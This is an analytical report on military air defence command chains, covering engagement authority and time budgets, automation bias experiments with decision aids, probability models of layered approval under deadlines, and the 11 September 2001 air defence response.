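# Automation bias, slow approval and unauthorised fire in military command systems

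## From detection to fire: who decides and how much time there is

A military command system is the arrangement of sensors, computers, people and rules through which armed forces decide whether to use a weapon. People at the lowest level watch the screens and work the launchers, but the right to order fire usually sits higher in the hierarchy. Sensors and software can now find and sort an incoming threat faster than a request to fire can travel up that hierarchy and be answered. The approval may therefore arrive too late to be of use, or a person or a machine may fire without it. Even prompt approval is of little use if the person who gives it only repeats the machine's error. This can happen through automation bias, an over-reliance on an automated system's output that leads people to act on its wrong advice or to miss what it failed to flag.

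Armed forces are handing more of this work to software. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a June 2026 Bloomberg story carried by NDTV, reported that the Pentagon had revised its targeting doctrine in April without publishing it. The revised doctrine describes future systems "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

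Air defence shows the problem most plainly, and the United States has published its air defence procedures in some detail. The main text is *JP 3-01*, the American joint forces' manual on countering air and missile threats. The U.S. Air Force's *Summary of Key Changes for AFDP 3-01, Counterair Operations* records that a revision of the manual appeared in April 2023. The steps below come from the previous edition. Terms and procedures differ somewhat between services and between allies.

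### One warning, step by step

Suppose a missile battery guards an air base and its radar picks up a fast object coming in low. This is only a *detection*, a radar return that might be a missile, an aircraft or a patch of weather. A computer process or a human operator must evaluate it before it becomes a *track*, a digital record of one object under a label that other units can share. The computer does most of this work while the operator watches for clutter and duplicates, and nobody needs authority to use force at this stage.

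The next step is to *classify* the track as friendly, hostile, neutral or unknown. Physical evidence can come from someone looking at the object or from "identification, friend or foe", a system in which the battery sends a radio query that a friendly aircraft's transponder answers. Other evidence is only about behaviour. An aircraft that keeps to the assigned routes and heights counts as friendly, and one that strays from them may count as hostile if nothing better identifies it. An operator can weigh this evidence by hand, or the weapon system can do it automatically. *JP 3-01* lists speed in a crowded sky as the advantage of the automatic method, and friendly fire, attacks on civilians and accidental protection of the enemy as its risks. Assigning the label requires its own authority, which commanders normally delegate to the tactical level.

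Software can then rank the tracks by threat and *recommend* the most urgent ones to the operator for engagement. Software that classifies, ranks or recommends but leaves the decision to a person is called a decision-support system. While the operator considers the list, a commander may already order the battery to aim at a target and follow it. This requires "commit authority", which covers only preparation. The battery still needs separate permission to shoot, even where one officer holds both powers.

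*Approving* the shot requires engagement authority, the right to order a weapon to fire, which is held at a stated level of command. It starts with the joint force commander, who is in charge of all the services in a theatre of war. The joint force commander normally passes it to an area air defence commander, who may pass it on to regional commanders and the sector commanders under them. It can go further down, to a battalion's fire direction centre or a single fire unit. The level depends on the target. In the manual's example, the lowest short-range units may decide for themselves to fire at cruise missiles and drones, and surface-to-air missile units may decide to fire at ballistic missiles. Permission to fire at an aircraft normally stays with the sector commander or higher.

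That arrangement makes sense because an aircraft, unlike a cruise missile, may carry friendly forces or civilians. But the classification determines who must approve the shot, so a crew or computer that mistakes an aircraft for a cruise missile both misleads the approving officer and removes that officer from the decision.

Once someone has given the order, the battery *fires*. The machine calculates the course and guides the interceptor. The operator presses the button or, in an automatic mode, watches and can stop the engagement. Finally, the sensors help the crew *assess* whether the interceptor hit. Where there is room, planners place batteries so the crew can shoot, check the result and shoot again. This saves interceptors but takes time.

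### Rules of engagement and delegation

Rules of engagement are directives that set when, and within what limits, forces may start or continue to fight. For example, they can forbid a pilot to fire at a target beyond visual range or across a border. Air defenders also work under a weapons control status, which a commander can change during the day. Under "weapons free", a crew may fire at anything it has not identified as friendly. Under "weapons tight", it may fire only at targets it has identified as hostile, and under "weapons hold", only in self-defence or on a direct order.

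Delegation means passing engagement authority to a lower level, or to a machine, under stated conditions. When commanders do this before a crisis, it is usually called pre-delegation. The U.S. Air Force's *Point Defense of Air Bases* (2025), an advisory paper without binding force, recommends delegating air defence authorities to the "lowest practical level" that the rules and the commander's plan allow. It also warns that at bases inside the United States, where local, state and federal agencies all have a say, coordination can delay the response and put its effectiveness at risk unless planners settle it in advance.

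Keeping engagement authority at a higher level lowers the chance of shooting at friendly aircraft, because under centralised control a fire unit must ask that level about every track. *JP 3-01* also lets the joint force commander keep engagement authority, while delegating the power to prepare, "to prevent inadvertent escalation by a lower-level command". Under decentralised control the higher level only monitors and steps in by exception, so units fire on hostile targets sooner but with a weaker check on each shot.

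Self-defence is an exception to all of this. American unit commanders always keep the right, and the obligation, to defend their own unit against a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent, so a captain who fires at an incoming missile without asking anyone has not broken the chain of command. The limits of the exception are less clear when it rests on hostile intent, because a crew has to judge what someone else means to do, often from a dot on a screen.

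### The time budget

The time budget is the time between detecting a threat and the last moment a response can still work. For an interceptor, it is the distance the threat still has to cover divided by the threat's speed, minus the interceptor's flight time.

In this invented example, a ship's radar detects a low-flying missile at 30 kilometres, and the crew must destroy it at least 3 kilometres from the ship. At 300 metres per second, the missile covers the 27 kilometres to that point in 90 seconds. The ship's interceptor flies at 600 metres per second and takes 5 seconds to get there, which leaves a time budget of 85 seconds between detection and launch. If the missile flies three times as fast, it covers the 27 kilometres in 30 seconds and the budget falls to 25 seconds. If the crew also wants time for a second shot, with 3 seconds to see whether the first one hit, it must launch the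 first interceptor within about 5 seconds of detection.

Every step before the shot, including tracking and classification, uses some of this time. If approval has to pass through three levels of command, and each needs 10 seconds to hear the request, understand it and answer, approval takes 30 seconds. That fits easily into 85 seconds but not into 25.

Nuclear warning allows more time. A missile that covers 10,000 kilometres at an average of 6 kilometres per second (illustrative figures again) arrives after about 28 minutes. If sensors and staff take five minutes to detect and confirm the attack, and it takes five more for an order to reach the launch crews and for their missiles to leave, about 18 minutes remain. In that time someone must decide whether to launch a retaliatory strike before the attacker's warheads land, and in the United States only the president can order it. Eighteen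 minutes may be less adequate for that decision than 85 seconds is for deciding whether to shoot down one missile.

### Where the person stands, and what happens if nobody answers

Writers on military AI usually place the human in one of three positions, and an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief gives the common definitions. With a human in the loop, the weapon can use force only after a person has authorised it. With a human on the loop, the weapon selects targets and fires without asking, but a person supervises it and can override it. With a human out of the loop, nobody authorises, supervises or intervenes. These are working labels, and Outlook India notes that states have not agreed on them as legal categories.

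Two kinds of Ukrainian interceptor drone are highly automated, but engagement authority has passed to the machine in only one of them. The Octopus can destroy an incoming Russian drone without a person approving each intercept, according to The Cipher Brief. With the other type, which Ukraine's defence ministry described in June 2026, the operator picks the target and gives the order, and the drone then does the rest of the flying.

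The Pentagon's 2023 directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator" (quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems*, 2023). The definition includes weapons that an operator supervises, so an autonomous weapon may still have a human on the loop. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, treats the meaning of the term as still in dispute. The wording may change, since a presidential memorandum ordered an update of the directive in June 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands*).

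How much control a human has over a shot depends on the time available as well as on their formal role. An operator who can veto a shot is on the loop whether they have 25 seconds or a second and a half, but they can do very little in a second and a half.

For this reason the default at the deadline deserves as much attention as the three positions. The default is what the system does, hold or fire, if no decision arrives within the time budget. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes the operating modes of the American Patriot and Aegis air defence systems, and two of these modes have opposite defaults. In the semi-automatic mode the machine identifies threats but a person must order each engagement, so the system holds fire if the operator freezes or is still waiting for headquarters. In the automatic mode the machine fires at whatever meets its set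 parameters unless a person halts it, so the same delay lets it fire. Whoever selected the mode, perhaps hours earlier, therefore decided what happens when the operator does not act.

Lost communications raise the same issue. The Department of Defense directive in force until 2023 required unmanned platforms with semi-autonomous weapons to be designed not to pick new targets on their own once the link failed. But under *JP 3-01*, a crewed battery that loses every link to headquarters keeps operating, and its commander takes full responsibility for engagements, within the existing rules and the last orders received.

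### Unauthorised, mistaken and accidental fire

Suppose the battery at the air base shoots down a friendly aircraft. If the rules allowed only the sector commander to authorise fire on aircraft, and the crew fired without asking and without grounds for self-defence, this was an unauthorised response, and would have been even if the aircraft had been hostile. If the sector commander gave the order because the screen showed a hostile track, the fire was authorised but mistaken. If a software or wiring fault launched the missile without an order, it was a technical accident.

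News reports and official papers often treat these failures as one. The Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) aims to reduce failures that could lead to "unintended engagements". When the first version appeared in 2012, the Federation of American Scientists quoted its list of causes, which included human error, malfunctions, degraded communications and software coding errors. The list is useful to an engineer who wants fewer wrongful shots of any kind, but less useful for judging a chain of command, because the causes need different remedies. A stricter approval rule might stop a crew that fires on its own, but it does nothing about a false label that every level believes.

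In the best-known case, the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter in 1988 and shot it down, killing nearly 300 people.

Automatic modes make it harder to distinguish unauthorised fire from a mistake. If commanders have allowed a machine to fire at anything that meets certain parameters, and an airliner meets them, the machine has acted within delegated authority and the result counts as a mistake, partly by whoever set the parameters. If a fault makes the machine fire outside its parameters, the shot is literally unauthorised. But nobody decided to bypass a slow commander, so we can learn little about slow commanders from the case.

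### The claim, and what would count against it

This report tests the claim that when approval takes longer than the time available, a rigid hierarchy either holds fire too long or is bypassed. "Rigid" here means that engagement authority stays at one level however little time there is.

Stated this way, the claim is partly arithmetic. If approval takes 30 seconds and only 25 are available, the response comes either late or without approval. Evidence is needed to show how often real approval chains take longer than the threat allows, and whether real hierarchies are as rigid as the claim supposes. American doctrine is plainly meant to avoid that rigidity, since it delegates authority by type of target and includes a standing right of self-defence. Delegation might solve the problem, or it might make fewer responses late while causing more of them to hit the wrong target.

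Several kinds of evidence would weaken the claim. One is a record of units that had to ask a higher level for permission, had very little time, and still received it and fired before the deadline. Another is late responses caused by sensors that missed the threat, or by crews that doubted what they saw, when permission was readily available. A third is unauthorised fire by people who had ample time to ask, since anger, poor discipline or a misread order would explain it better than a slow chain of command. Finally, if forces with pre-delegated authority made no more mistakes than forces under central control, pre-delegation would be an easy solution to the dilemma, which would then matter much less.

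Wrongful shots that the proper commander approved in time do not support the claim either, even when time was short. In those cases the chain of command was fast enough but the identification was wrong, so quicker approval would only have made the shot happen sooner.

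## Automation bias: what the experiments measured

Psychologists have studied automation bias since the 1990s, at first mostly in simulated cockpits. People make *errors of omission* when they miss something because the automation did not alert them, and *errors of commission* when they follow its wrong advice, either without checking it or despite evidence against it. An air defence crew makes an error of omission if it overlooks a missile because the software raised no alert, and an error of commission if it fires at an airliner because the software labelled it hostile.

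### The cockpit experiments

The American researchers Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka ran the founding experiments on automation bias with NASA. *Automation*, Skitka's report to the agency, describes one with 80 students on a simple flight simulator. Each student used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, pressed a button whenever the aircraft passed a marked point on a map, and watched a set of gauges. When a gauge moved into the red, the student had ten seconds to press the matching button. Half the students also had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to press. The researchers told this group that the aid sometimes made mistakes but that the gauges and the map were always right.

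Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on six others. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed an average of 0.18 of the same six, so general inattention can't explain the difference. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although they could have detected every error by checking the gauges or the map. Of the 39 students in that count, one followed none and nine followed all six.

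Other writers have made this result sound worse than it was. Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, wrote that 39 out of 40 students "almost always followed" wrong directives, but most of them followed between two and five of the six. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) treated the gap between the two groups as a warning about modern cockpit design. The aided group still did better overall, with about 89 correct responses out of 100 against 84 for the unaided group, because the aid was right far more often than it was wrong. Whether that improvement justifies the new errors depends on how serious each error is, and in air defence one new error could easily outweigh five extra correct responses.

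Pilots make the same kinds of error as students on a simulator. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested pilots of "glass cockpit" aircraft, in which computer screens replace most of the old dials, on simulated flights with chances for both kinds of error. When the pilots later explained their decisions, they were liable to "remember" cues that they had expected but that had not been there. Investigators of a wrongful shot should therefore not rely on the crew's answer alone when they ask whether the crew checked the screen.

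### Why people stop checking

A person who follows a computer's wrong instruction may never have looked at the gauges, or may have seen that they contradicted it and believed the computer anyway. To find out which, Skitka gave 70 students a written scenario about an aircraft in trouble. The computer reported that engine 1 was on fire, while the gauges showed that engine 1 was fine and engine 2 was failing. The students chose which engine to shut down in 18 versions of the scenario, each stating how often the computer and the gauges were right. In one version, the computer was right 50% of the time and the gauges 80%.

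When students could see that the computer and the gauges disagreed, most followed whichever was more reliable. When the two were equally reliable, the students had no significant preference. They averaged 0.01 on a scale from −1 (always the gauges) to +1 (always the computer). In a second scenario, 69 other students decided whether to stop an overheating car, and the average was −0.01. Skitka concluded that people make errors of commission mainly because they don't look at the other evidence. These findings are limited because the students had nothing at stake and faced no real emergency, and some individuals clearly favoured the computer or the gauges. But if she is right, a display that puts the contrary evidence next to the recommendation should help more than a general warning to be careful.

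Cummings, an engineer then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, puts more weight on authority. She argues that the interfaces for controlling weapons such as cruise missiles, which an operator can redirect within minutes while they are in flight, can become a "moral buffer". The user is far from the target, comes to see the computer as a legitimate authority, and feels less responsible for the result. One of her examples is a military mission-planning tool whose help feature was a cheerful cartoon dog. She also argues, citing her earlier paper on time-critical decision aids, that automation bias is a particular problem in command and control, where there are many options and little time.

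Her evidence for the moral buffer comes mostly from other settings. She cites Stanley Milgram's experiments of the early 1960s, in which an experimenter told volunteers to give another person electric shocks, which were fake. In her account, 70% refused when they could see the victim and 35% when they could not. She also cites interviews with 29 computer science students, who held computers at least partly responsible for computer errors. Neither study measured whether missile operators accept bad advice.

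Some of Skitka's data fit the idea that people defer to the computer. Students who agreed more strongly that the aid let them off-load responsibility also made more errors, with correlations of 0.44 for omission errors and 0.66 for commission errors. But they answered that question after the flights, so they may have been explaining their performance to themselves. People who deferred to the computer should also have followed it in the written scenarios, but on average participants did not.

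Workload does not explain the simulator results well. The joystick task needed constant attention, which left less attention for the gauges, but both groups did the same task and rated the session equally difficult. Only the group with the aid missed many events. A heavy workload may still make people rely more on an aid when they have one.

People can also lose the habit of checking a reliable aid. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, who found that people made significantly more of these errors with automation that was always highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. The 2024 brief by Kahn and colleagues gives the example of Jon McNeill, then Tesla's president, who tested the company's Autopilot in 2016 and wrote afterwards: "I got so comfortable under Autopilot that I ended up blowing by exits".

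A more reliable machine can still be safer even if its operator checks it less. Suppose, using invented figures, that a machine is wrong in 10 cases out of 100 and its operator catches half of the errors, so five get through. An improved machine is wrong in one case out of 100, and the operator, who now rarely checks, catches a tenth of its errors, so fewer than one in 100 cases ends in an error. But the operator's approval has become almost worthless as a safeguard, and an official who counts on it will overestimate the protection it gives.

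### A second person, and someone to answer to

A military hierarchy adds more people to a decision and makes each of them answerable to someone. Mosier and Skitka tested both.

In the first test, reported in *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka et al., 2000), 48 students flew the simulator alone and 96 flew in pairs. Both members of each pair were responsible for watching the instruments, while the pilot also handled the joystick and buttons and the co-pilot also did multiplication problems. On average, participants missed 1.85 of six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of six wrong instructions. Having a second person made no significant difference to either figure. A related NASA simulation found the same errors in crews of two pilots, but it had no solo pilots for comparison.

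One possible reason is "social loafing", the tendency to make less effort in a group than alone. Skitka describes earlier research in which people watching a screen for brief flashes made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as they did alone. Cummings concludes from such research that designers might protect accountability by involving as few people as possible in each decision, which conflicts with the instinct to add another approver after an accident.

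The experiment's result may not apply to a chain of command, because the co-pilot sat beside the pilot and watched the same display. A commander at another headquarters may have a different radar picture, more experience and fewer distractions, any of which could help them catch an error. They are unlikely to catch it, though, if the same software produced everything on their screen.

The results on accountability conflict. Skitka, Mosier and their NASA colleague Mark Burdick required students to justify their strategies and results in simulated flights. Cummings reports that these students made fewer errors of both kinds and performed better overall. But when Mosier and colleagues imposed accountability on glass-cockpit pilots, it made no significant difference. Pilots who already felt accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation were more likely to double-check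 and less likely to err. The researchers noticed this link only in a later analysis, and it may just mean that careful pilots also tend to feel accountable.

Perhaps students improved because nobody had held them accountable before, while pilots already answer for their flying every day and an experimenter could add little to that. If so, knowing that a superior will review the shot may make a new operator more careful but have much less effect on an experienced crew.

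### Identifying aircraft with an AI's advice

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; final version 2024), Horowitz and Kahn studied the same question with a military task and a much larger sample of 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Each person learned to tell their own country's aircraft from an enemy's by the shape of the wings, wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had 10 or 7 seconds to identify each of ten aircraft whose features were partly or fully hidden.

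In most rounds, respondents then received advice from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", described either as having "undergone extensive testing and training" for the task or as still being tested and trained. The researchers decided at random whether the advice was right. Respondents could then keep or change their first answer. In the remaining rounds they received no advice, and their first answer stood.

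With other factors held constant, people with the least background in AI changed their answer after an estimated 20% of the AI's recommendations. The estimate peaked at 25% for people with a middling background and fell to 16% for those with the most. The background score combined knowledge, familiarity and experience. Horowitz and Kahn see a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge of a subject are overconfident about it. They think people who know nothing about AI are wary of it, people who know a little trust it too much, and people who know a lot have learned when to question it.

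The curve counts every change of answer, including changes from a wrong answer to a right one, so it shows how much people relied on the AI and only indirectly whether they relied on it too much. A separate comparison of people who had done badly during practice provides better support. Among them, those with more AI background used the advice more accurately, with the success rate rising from around 50% to nearly 70%. The far end of the curve is also based on few people, since only 25 of about 9,000 respondents answered both of the survey's quiz questions on AI correctly.

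Confidence in one's own skill mattered as well. People who got every practice round wrong changed their answer after more than 25% of the AI's recommendations, compared with 18% for those with a perfect score. People also changed their answers more often in the harder rounds, by about three percentage points. This is reasonable, since advice is most useful to someone who is unsure, but it also means that people rely more on the AI when they are less able to check its recommendations.

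### West Point cadets against the public

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were also 25 or younger and had attended university. They thought officers might rely on the machine more because they are under pressure to act fast, or be more careful with it because of their military training.

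The cadets were less likely than members of the public to drop their own answer for a wrong one from the AI. In the easier rounds, where anyone could check the aircraft against the guide, the public did this 9.0% of the time and the cadets 3.9%. Those figures are shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which the advice was right and nobody could make this error. Counting only rounds with wrong advice, and adjusting for differences such as age, sex and practice scores, Kahn and colleagues estimate 18.2% for the public and 8.3%, or about one round in twelve, for the cadets. These estimates are a better guide to how people respond when the AI is wrong.

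The paper's other percentages also have different bases, so they are easy to confuse.

| Result | Public | Cadets | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong AI advice | 9.0% | 3.9% | Share of all easier rounds with AI advice, right or wrong |
| Followed wrong AI advice (adjusted) | 18.2% | 8.3% | Estimated share of easier rounds in which the AI was wrong |
| "Algorithm aversion" | 45.1% | 44.4% | Share of all easier rounds with AI advice in which it was right and the person did not switch to it |
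| Changed answer, in the tables | 23% | 14% | Share of all rounds with advice, from an AI or a human |
| Changed answer, in the text | 11.6% | 6.5% | Undefined in the paper |

In the last row, the figures from the text and the tables differ, although they appear to describe the same thing. The lower figures might count only changes towards wrong advice, but the paper does not explain the difference. Either way, cadets changed their answers much less often than the public.

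The lower figures also show a difference between the groups. Cadets changed their answer in 8.5% of cases when the adviser was described as well tested and in 4.6% when it was described as still in testing. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made no significant difference to them (6.5% against 6.1%). Neither factor made a significant difference to the public. Kahn and colleagues take the cadets' response to testing as a sign of well-calibrated trust, and outside the laboratory a tested system does deserve more trust than an untested one. In the experiment, however, the "well-tested" adviser was wrong as often as the other. An officer who trusts a system because it passed its tests can still be misled if the enemy does something the tests did not include.

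The figures on algorithm aversion, or rejecting correct advice from an automated system, are harder to trust. They seem to show that both groups rejected good advice far more often than they accepted bad advice. But the AI was right in only about half of the cadets' 516 easier rounds, so the 229 cases counted as aversion would mean that cadets rejected nearly nine out of ten correct recommendations. That is hard to believe of people who had identified 77% of the aircraft correctly during practice. More likely, the count includes cases where a cadet's first answer already agreed with the AI, so there was nothing to change. Kahn and colleagues say that a person who keeps an answer may simply be confident in it.

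Aversion to automation can be as deadly as automation bias. The Vincennes shootdown has been classed as a case of aversion, on the grounds that the crew rejected a correct output from the ship's system.

It is not clear why the cadets did better. They knew more about AI and were warier of it. More cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is on balance more accurate than humans, while the public clearly leaned the other way. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI explain the result, but say they can't prove it. Their regression gives little support to exposure to AI as an explanation, because AI background did not significantly predict the error once they accounted for West Point attendance. People who apply to a military academy may also differ from other students in ways the survey did not record.

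The comparison has other weaknesses. The public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and AI chatbots became familiar in between. Kahn and colleagues reply, reasonably, that recognising an aircraft by its wings does not depend on knowing about chatbots. The cadets were all at one American academy, while the public sample came from nine countries. The design also could not detect errors of omission, since respondents never had to notice something the AI had failed to mention.

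The biggest problem in applying these results to a chain of command is that the participants were cadets taking a 12-minute survey, not a serving crew. No superior was waiting for their answers, nobody would die if they were wrong, and they had to consider only one aircraft at a time.

Research on military personnel has mostly measured attitudes. Kahn and colleagues cite work by Paul Lushenko, including a 2025 experiment in the US military and a study of cadets co-written with Robert Sparrow. In their summary, participants trusted AI in theory but took a conservative view of how armed forces should use and oversee it. That is encouraging, but an officer who expresses caution in a questionnaire can still authorise fire when the screen shows a hostile track.

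### What reduced the errors

Skitka's experiment with pairs also tested two simple remedies. The ordinary training told students that they could check the aid's instructions, and a stricter version told them that they must. For half the participants, the display also added the word "Verify" to every instruction. Neither the stricter training nor the prompt significantly reduced errors of either kind.

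Another group of students learned what the two errors are, why people make them and how to avoid them. They followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, about a third fewer than the 3.84 followed after the ordinary training. The training did not reduce errors of omission. This is probably because a wrong instruction gives a trained person something to check, whereas nothing prompts a check when the machine gives no alert.

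Tesla has also relied on reminders. In December 2023 it recalled two million vehicles and issued a software update that made its alerts to inattentive drivers more prominent. According to the 2024 brief, drivers could easily ignore the accompanying instructions, and in April 2024 the American road safety regulator opened a new investigation that covered the update.

Changing the task may work better than reminding people to be careful. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite a 2025 review which found that the most effective designs get users to question the machine's output and verify it independently. This fits Skitka's conclusion that the main problem is that people fail to check. Adding an explanation to the recommendation is less reliable, because explanations that are too simple or too hard to follow can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

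Armed forces have an advantage over car makers because they choose who operates a system and can train and test those people first. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, argues that they could therefore manage automation bias better than companies do. She also points out that more human intervention is not always safer. When a catapult launches an F/A-18 fighter from an aircraft carrier, the fighter's computer sets its angle. The pilot still has to watch closely, but the US Navy tells pilots to keep their hands off the stick because manual corrections make a crash more likely.

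Independent checking also takes time. Skitka recorded whether her students responded to each event, but not how quickly, and they only had to glance at another part of the same screen to check. An air defence crew that wants a second source may have to query a transponder again or call another unit. Against the faster missile in the earlier example, the crew would have to do this within a time budget of 25 seconds, before anyone at a higher level had heard the request.

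## How levels of approval add delay and what they filter out

In a chain of command, several people check the same decision one after another. Each extra person may catch an error the others missed, but may also refuse a necessary shot. Either way, each person takes time to answer.

### Approval in series and in parallel

An economic model explains the first two effects. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985; published in the American Economic Review in 1986) compares two ways of organising people who must accept or reject projects and sometimes misjudge them. In a *hierarchy*, a lower bureau examines every project and passes the ones it accepts to a higher bureau, so a project goes ahead only if both accept it. In a *polyarchy*, two firms decide independently, and a project that one rejects can still go to the other, so it goes ahead if either accepts it.

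If each examiner accepts a certain kind of project with probability p, the hierarchy accepts it with probability p × p. The polyarchy accepts it with probability p + (1 − p) × p, because the second firm can accept a project that the first one refuses. The difference is 2p(1 − p), which is positive unless p is exactly 0 or 1. A polyarchy therefore accepts more good projects and more bad ones, even though its members are no better or worse at judging them.

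The same arithmetic applies to a request to open fire. Suppose, with invented figures, that an officer approves fire on 90% of real threats and 20% of false alarms. If two such officers decide independently and both must approve, they pass 81% of real threats and 4% of false alarms. If approval from either is enough, they pass 99% of real threats and 36% of false alarms.

Which rule is better depends on how many alarms are real and how bad each error is. If a missed threat is as bad as a wrongful shot, letting either officer approve is better only when more than 64% of alarms are real. If a wrongful shot is ten times as bad, about 95% of them must be real. Sah and Stiglitz reach the same conclusion in general terms, finding that the better the initial mix of projects, the stronger the case for a polyarchy. An air defence force has good reason to require several approvals in peacetime, when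 nearly every odd track is a harmless aircraft, but a battery under missile attack has much less reason to do so.

Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies*, add committees, which can fall between the two extremes, and study how many members should have to agree. If any two of three officers with the same invented error rates could approve a shot, they would pass 97% of real threats and 10% of false alarms. *The robustness of optimal organizational architectures* concludes that a pure hierarchy or a pure polyarchy is usually somewhat inefficient.

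Sah and Stiglitz include time among the drawbacks of evaluating a project, but the projects in their model remain available however long evaluation takes. A request to shoot down a missile can expire before it is approved.

### A worked example with a deadline

Suppose, for illustration, that three levels of command must all approve a shot, and each passes 90% of real threats and 20% of false alarms. If they judge independently, the chain passes 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 73% of real threats and 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of false alarms. It rejects more than 99% of false alarms, but also more than a quarter of real threats.

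This protection depends heavily on the officers judging independently. Suppose that in 30% of cases all three accept the machine's classification without question. Every alarm in the example starts with the machine classifying something as a threat, so in those cases all three approve. The chain then passes 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.008 = 31% of false alarms, which is worse than the 20% that one officer would pass by judging every case independently. This is a common-mode error, one fault that makes several checks fail at once. It is a realistic worry, since a second person made no significant difference in Skitka's flight simulator. The delay is unchanged if each officer still has to receive the request, read it and reply.

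Suppose three levels must answer in turn, from the lowest up, before a decision returns to the battery. Each takes 30 seconds on average, and the time limit is 60 seconds. The times follow an exponential distribution, so many answers come quickly, a few take very long, and an officer who has already taken a minute can expect to need just as much more time as one who has just begun. A single level would answer in time with probability 1 − e⁻² = 86%, where the 2 is the time limit divided by the average answering time. Three levels in sequence would finish in time with probability 1 − e⁻² × (1 + 2 + 2) = 32%.

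In the other 68% of cases, the deadline passes without an answer and the default decides what happens.

| Levels that must approve | Default at the deadline | Real threats fired on | False alarms fired on |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Hold | 78% | 17% |
| One | Fire | 91% | 31% |
| Three | Hold | 24% | 0.3% |
| Three | Fire | 91% | 68% |

When the system holds fire by default, the three-level chain responds to only 24% of real threats, because a response requires approval in time. When the system fires by default, it fires on 68% of false alarms, and nearly all of those shots happen because nobody answered in time. The officers are equally skilled and slow in both cases, so the default alone determines whether their slowness leads mainly to missed threats or to wrongful shots.

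The last row also shows that adding levels of approval can make a system less safe. When the default is to fire, a system with three levels hits no more real threats than a system with one, but hits more than twice as many false alarms. An official who adds a level after an accident, without checking whether the approvers can answer in time, may make another accident more likely.

None of these shots is an unauthorised response if commanders chose the default. But if the rule is to hold and the crew always fires anyway once the minute is up, the results are the same as in the "fire" row, except that the crew has broken the rules by choosing the default itself.

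### Changing the assumptions

Real answering times are unlikely to follow an exponential distribution exactly. If every level took exactly 30 seconds, the three would always need 90 seconds and never finish within the minute, so the 32% comes entirely from cases in which the officers happen to be quick. How dangerous a long chain is depends on the time available. With three minutes, the original chain finishes 94% of the time. It then responds to 68% of real threats if the default is to hold, and fires on 7% of false alarms if the default is to fire.

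Delays at different levels may also be linked, for example because jamming slows every level at once. If all three levels took equally long in each case, the chain would finish in time in 49% of cases rather than 32%, because the quick answers would fall in the same cases. A link between delay and difficulty would be worse, because officers probably take longest over ambiguous tracks, so the deadline would tend to pass in the cases that most need a second opinion.

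In the example, a refusal also takes effect only after all three levels have answered. In Sah and Stiglitz's hierarchy, a project that the lower bureau rejects goes no further. If any level could end the request this way, and the default were to fire, the chain would fire on about 20% of false alarms instead of 68%, because the first officer refuses four out of five and usually does so in time. It would also fire on fewer real threats, 83% instead of 91%. With a default of hold, the chain would still fire on only 24% of real threats, because approval would still need all three answers.

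Commanders could save time by asking all three levels at once. This would raise the chance of getting every answer within a minute from 32% to 65%, and the share of real threats met when the default is to hold fire from 24% to 47%. But it would also interrupt senior officers for every alarm, including those a junior officer would have dismissed.

### The air defence response on 11 September 2001

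When hijackers seized four airliners on 11 September 2001, American air defence depended on a long chain of requests. According to the 9/11 Commission's 2004 report, a civilian air traffic controller who suspected a hijacking would tell a supervisor, who would pass the news up to the headquarters of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in Washington. Headquarters would ask the Pentagon's command centre for a fighter escort, and the command centre would seek approval from the office of the secretary of defense. The order would then go down through NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command, to a regional sector and its pilots. The fighters were to follow the airliner from five miles behind, and only the president or the secretary of defense could order them to shoot it down.

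The military received its first warning because controllers in Boston ignored this procedure. FAA headquarters heard of a possible hijacking of American Airlines Flight 11 at 8:32 but did not contact the Pentagon's command centre. Boston contacted NORAD's northeastern sector directly, just before 8:38. The sector's commander phoned his superior, Major General Larry Arnold, for permission to launch two fighters. Arnold recalled telling him to "go ahead and scramble them, and we'll get authorities later". The order to launch came at 8:46, the same minute the airliner hit the North Tower, and the sector still did not know where to send the fighters. The sector had nine minutes' notice of this hijacking, more than it had for any of the other three.

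When United Airlines Flight 93 was hijacked, everyone followed the chain of command. FAA headquarters knew of the hijacking by 9:34. Two minutes later, controllers in Cleveland asked whether anyone had requested fighters, and offered to call a nearby base. The FAA's national command centre told them that people well above them had to make that decision. At 9:49, the command centre asked headquarters about requesting fighters, and an official replied that "everybody just left the room". The aircraft crashed in Pennsylvania at 10:03, after its passengers fought back. Headquarters had known of the hijacking for 29 minutes and never asked for military help. The sector first heard of it at 10:07, from Cleveland.

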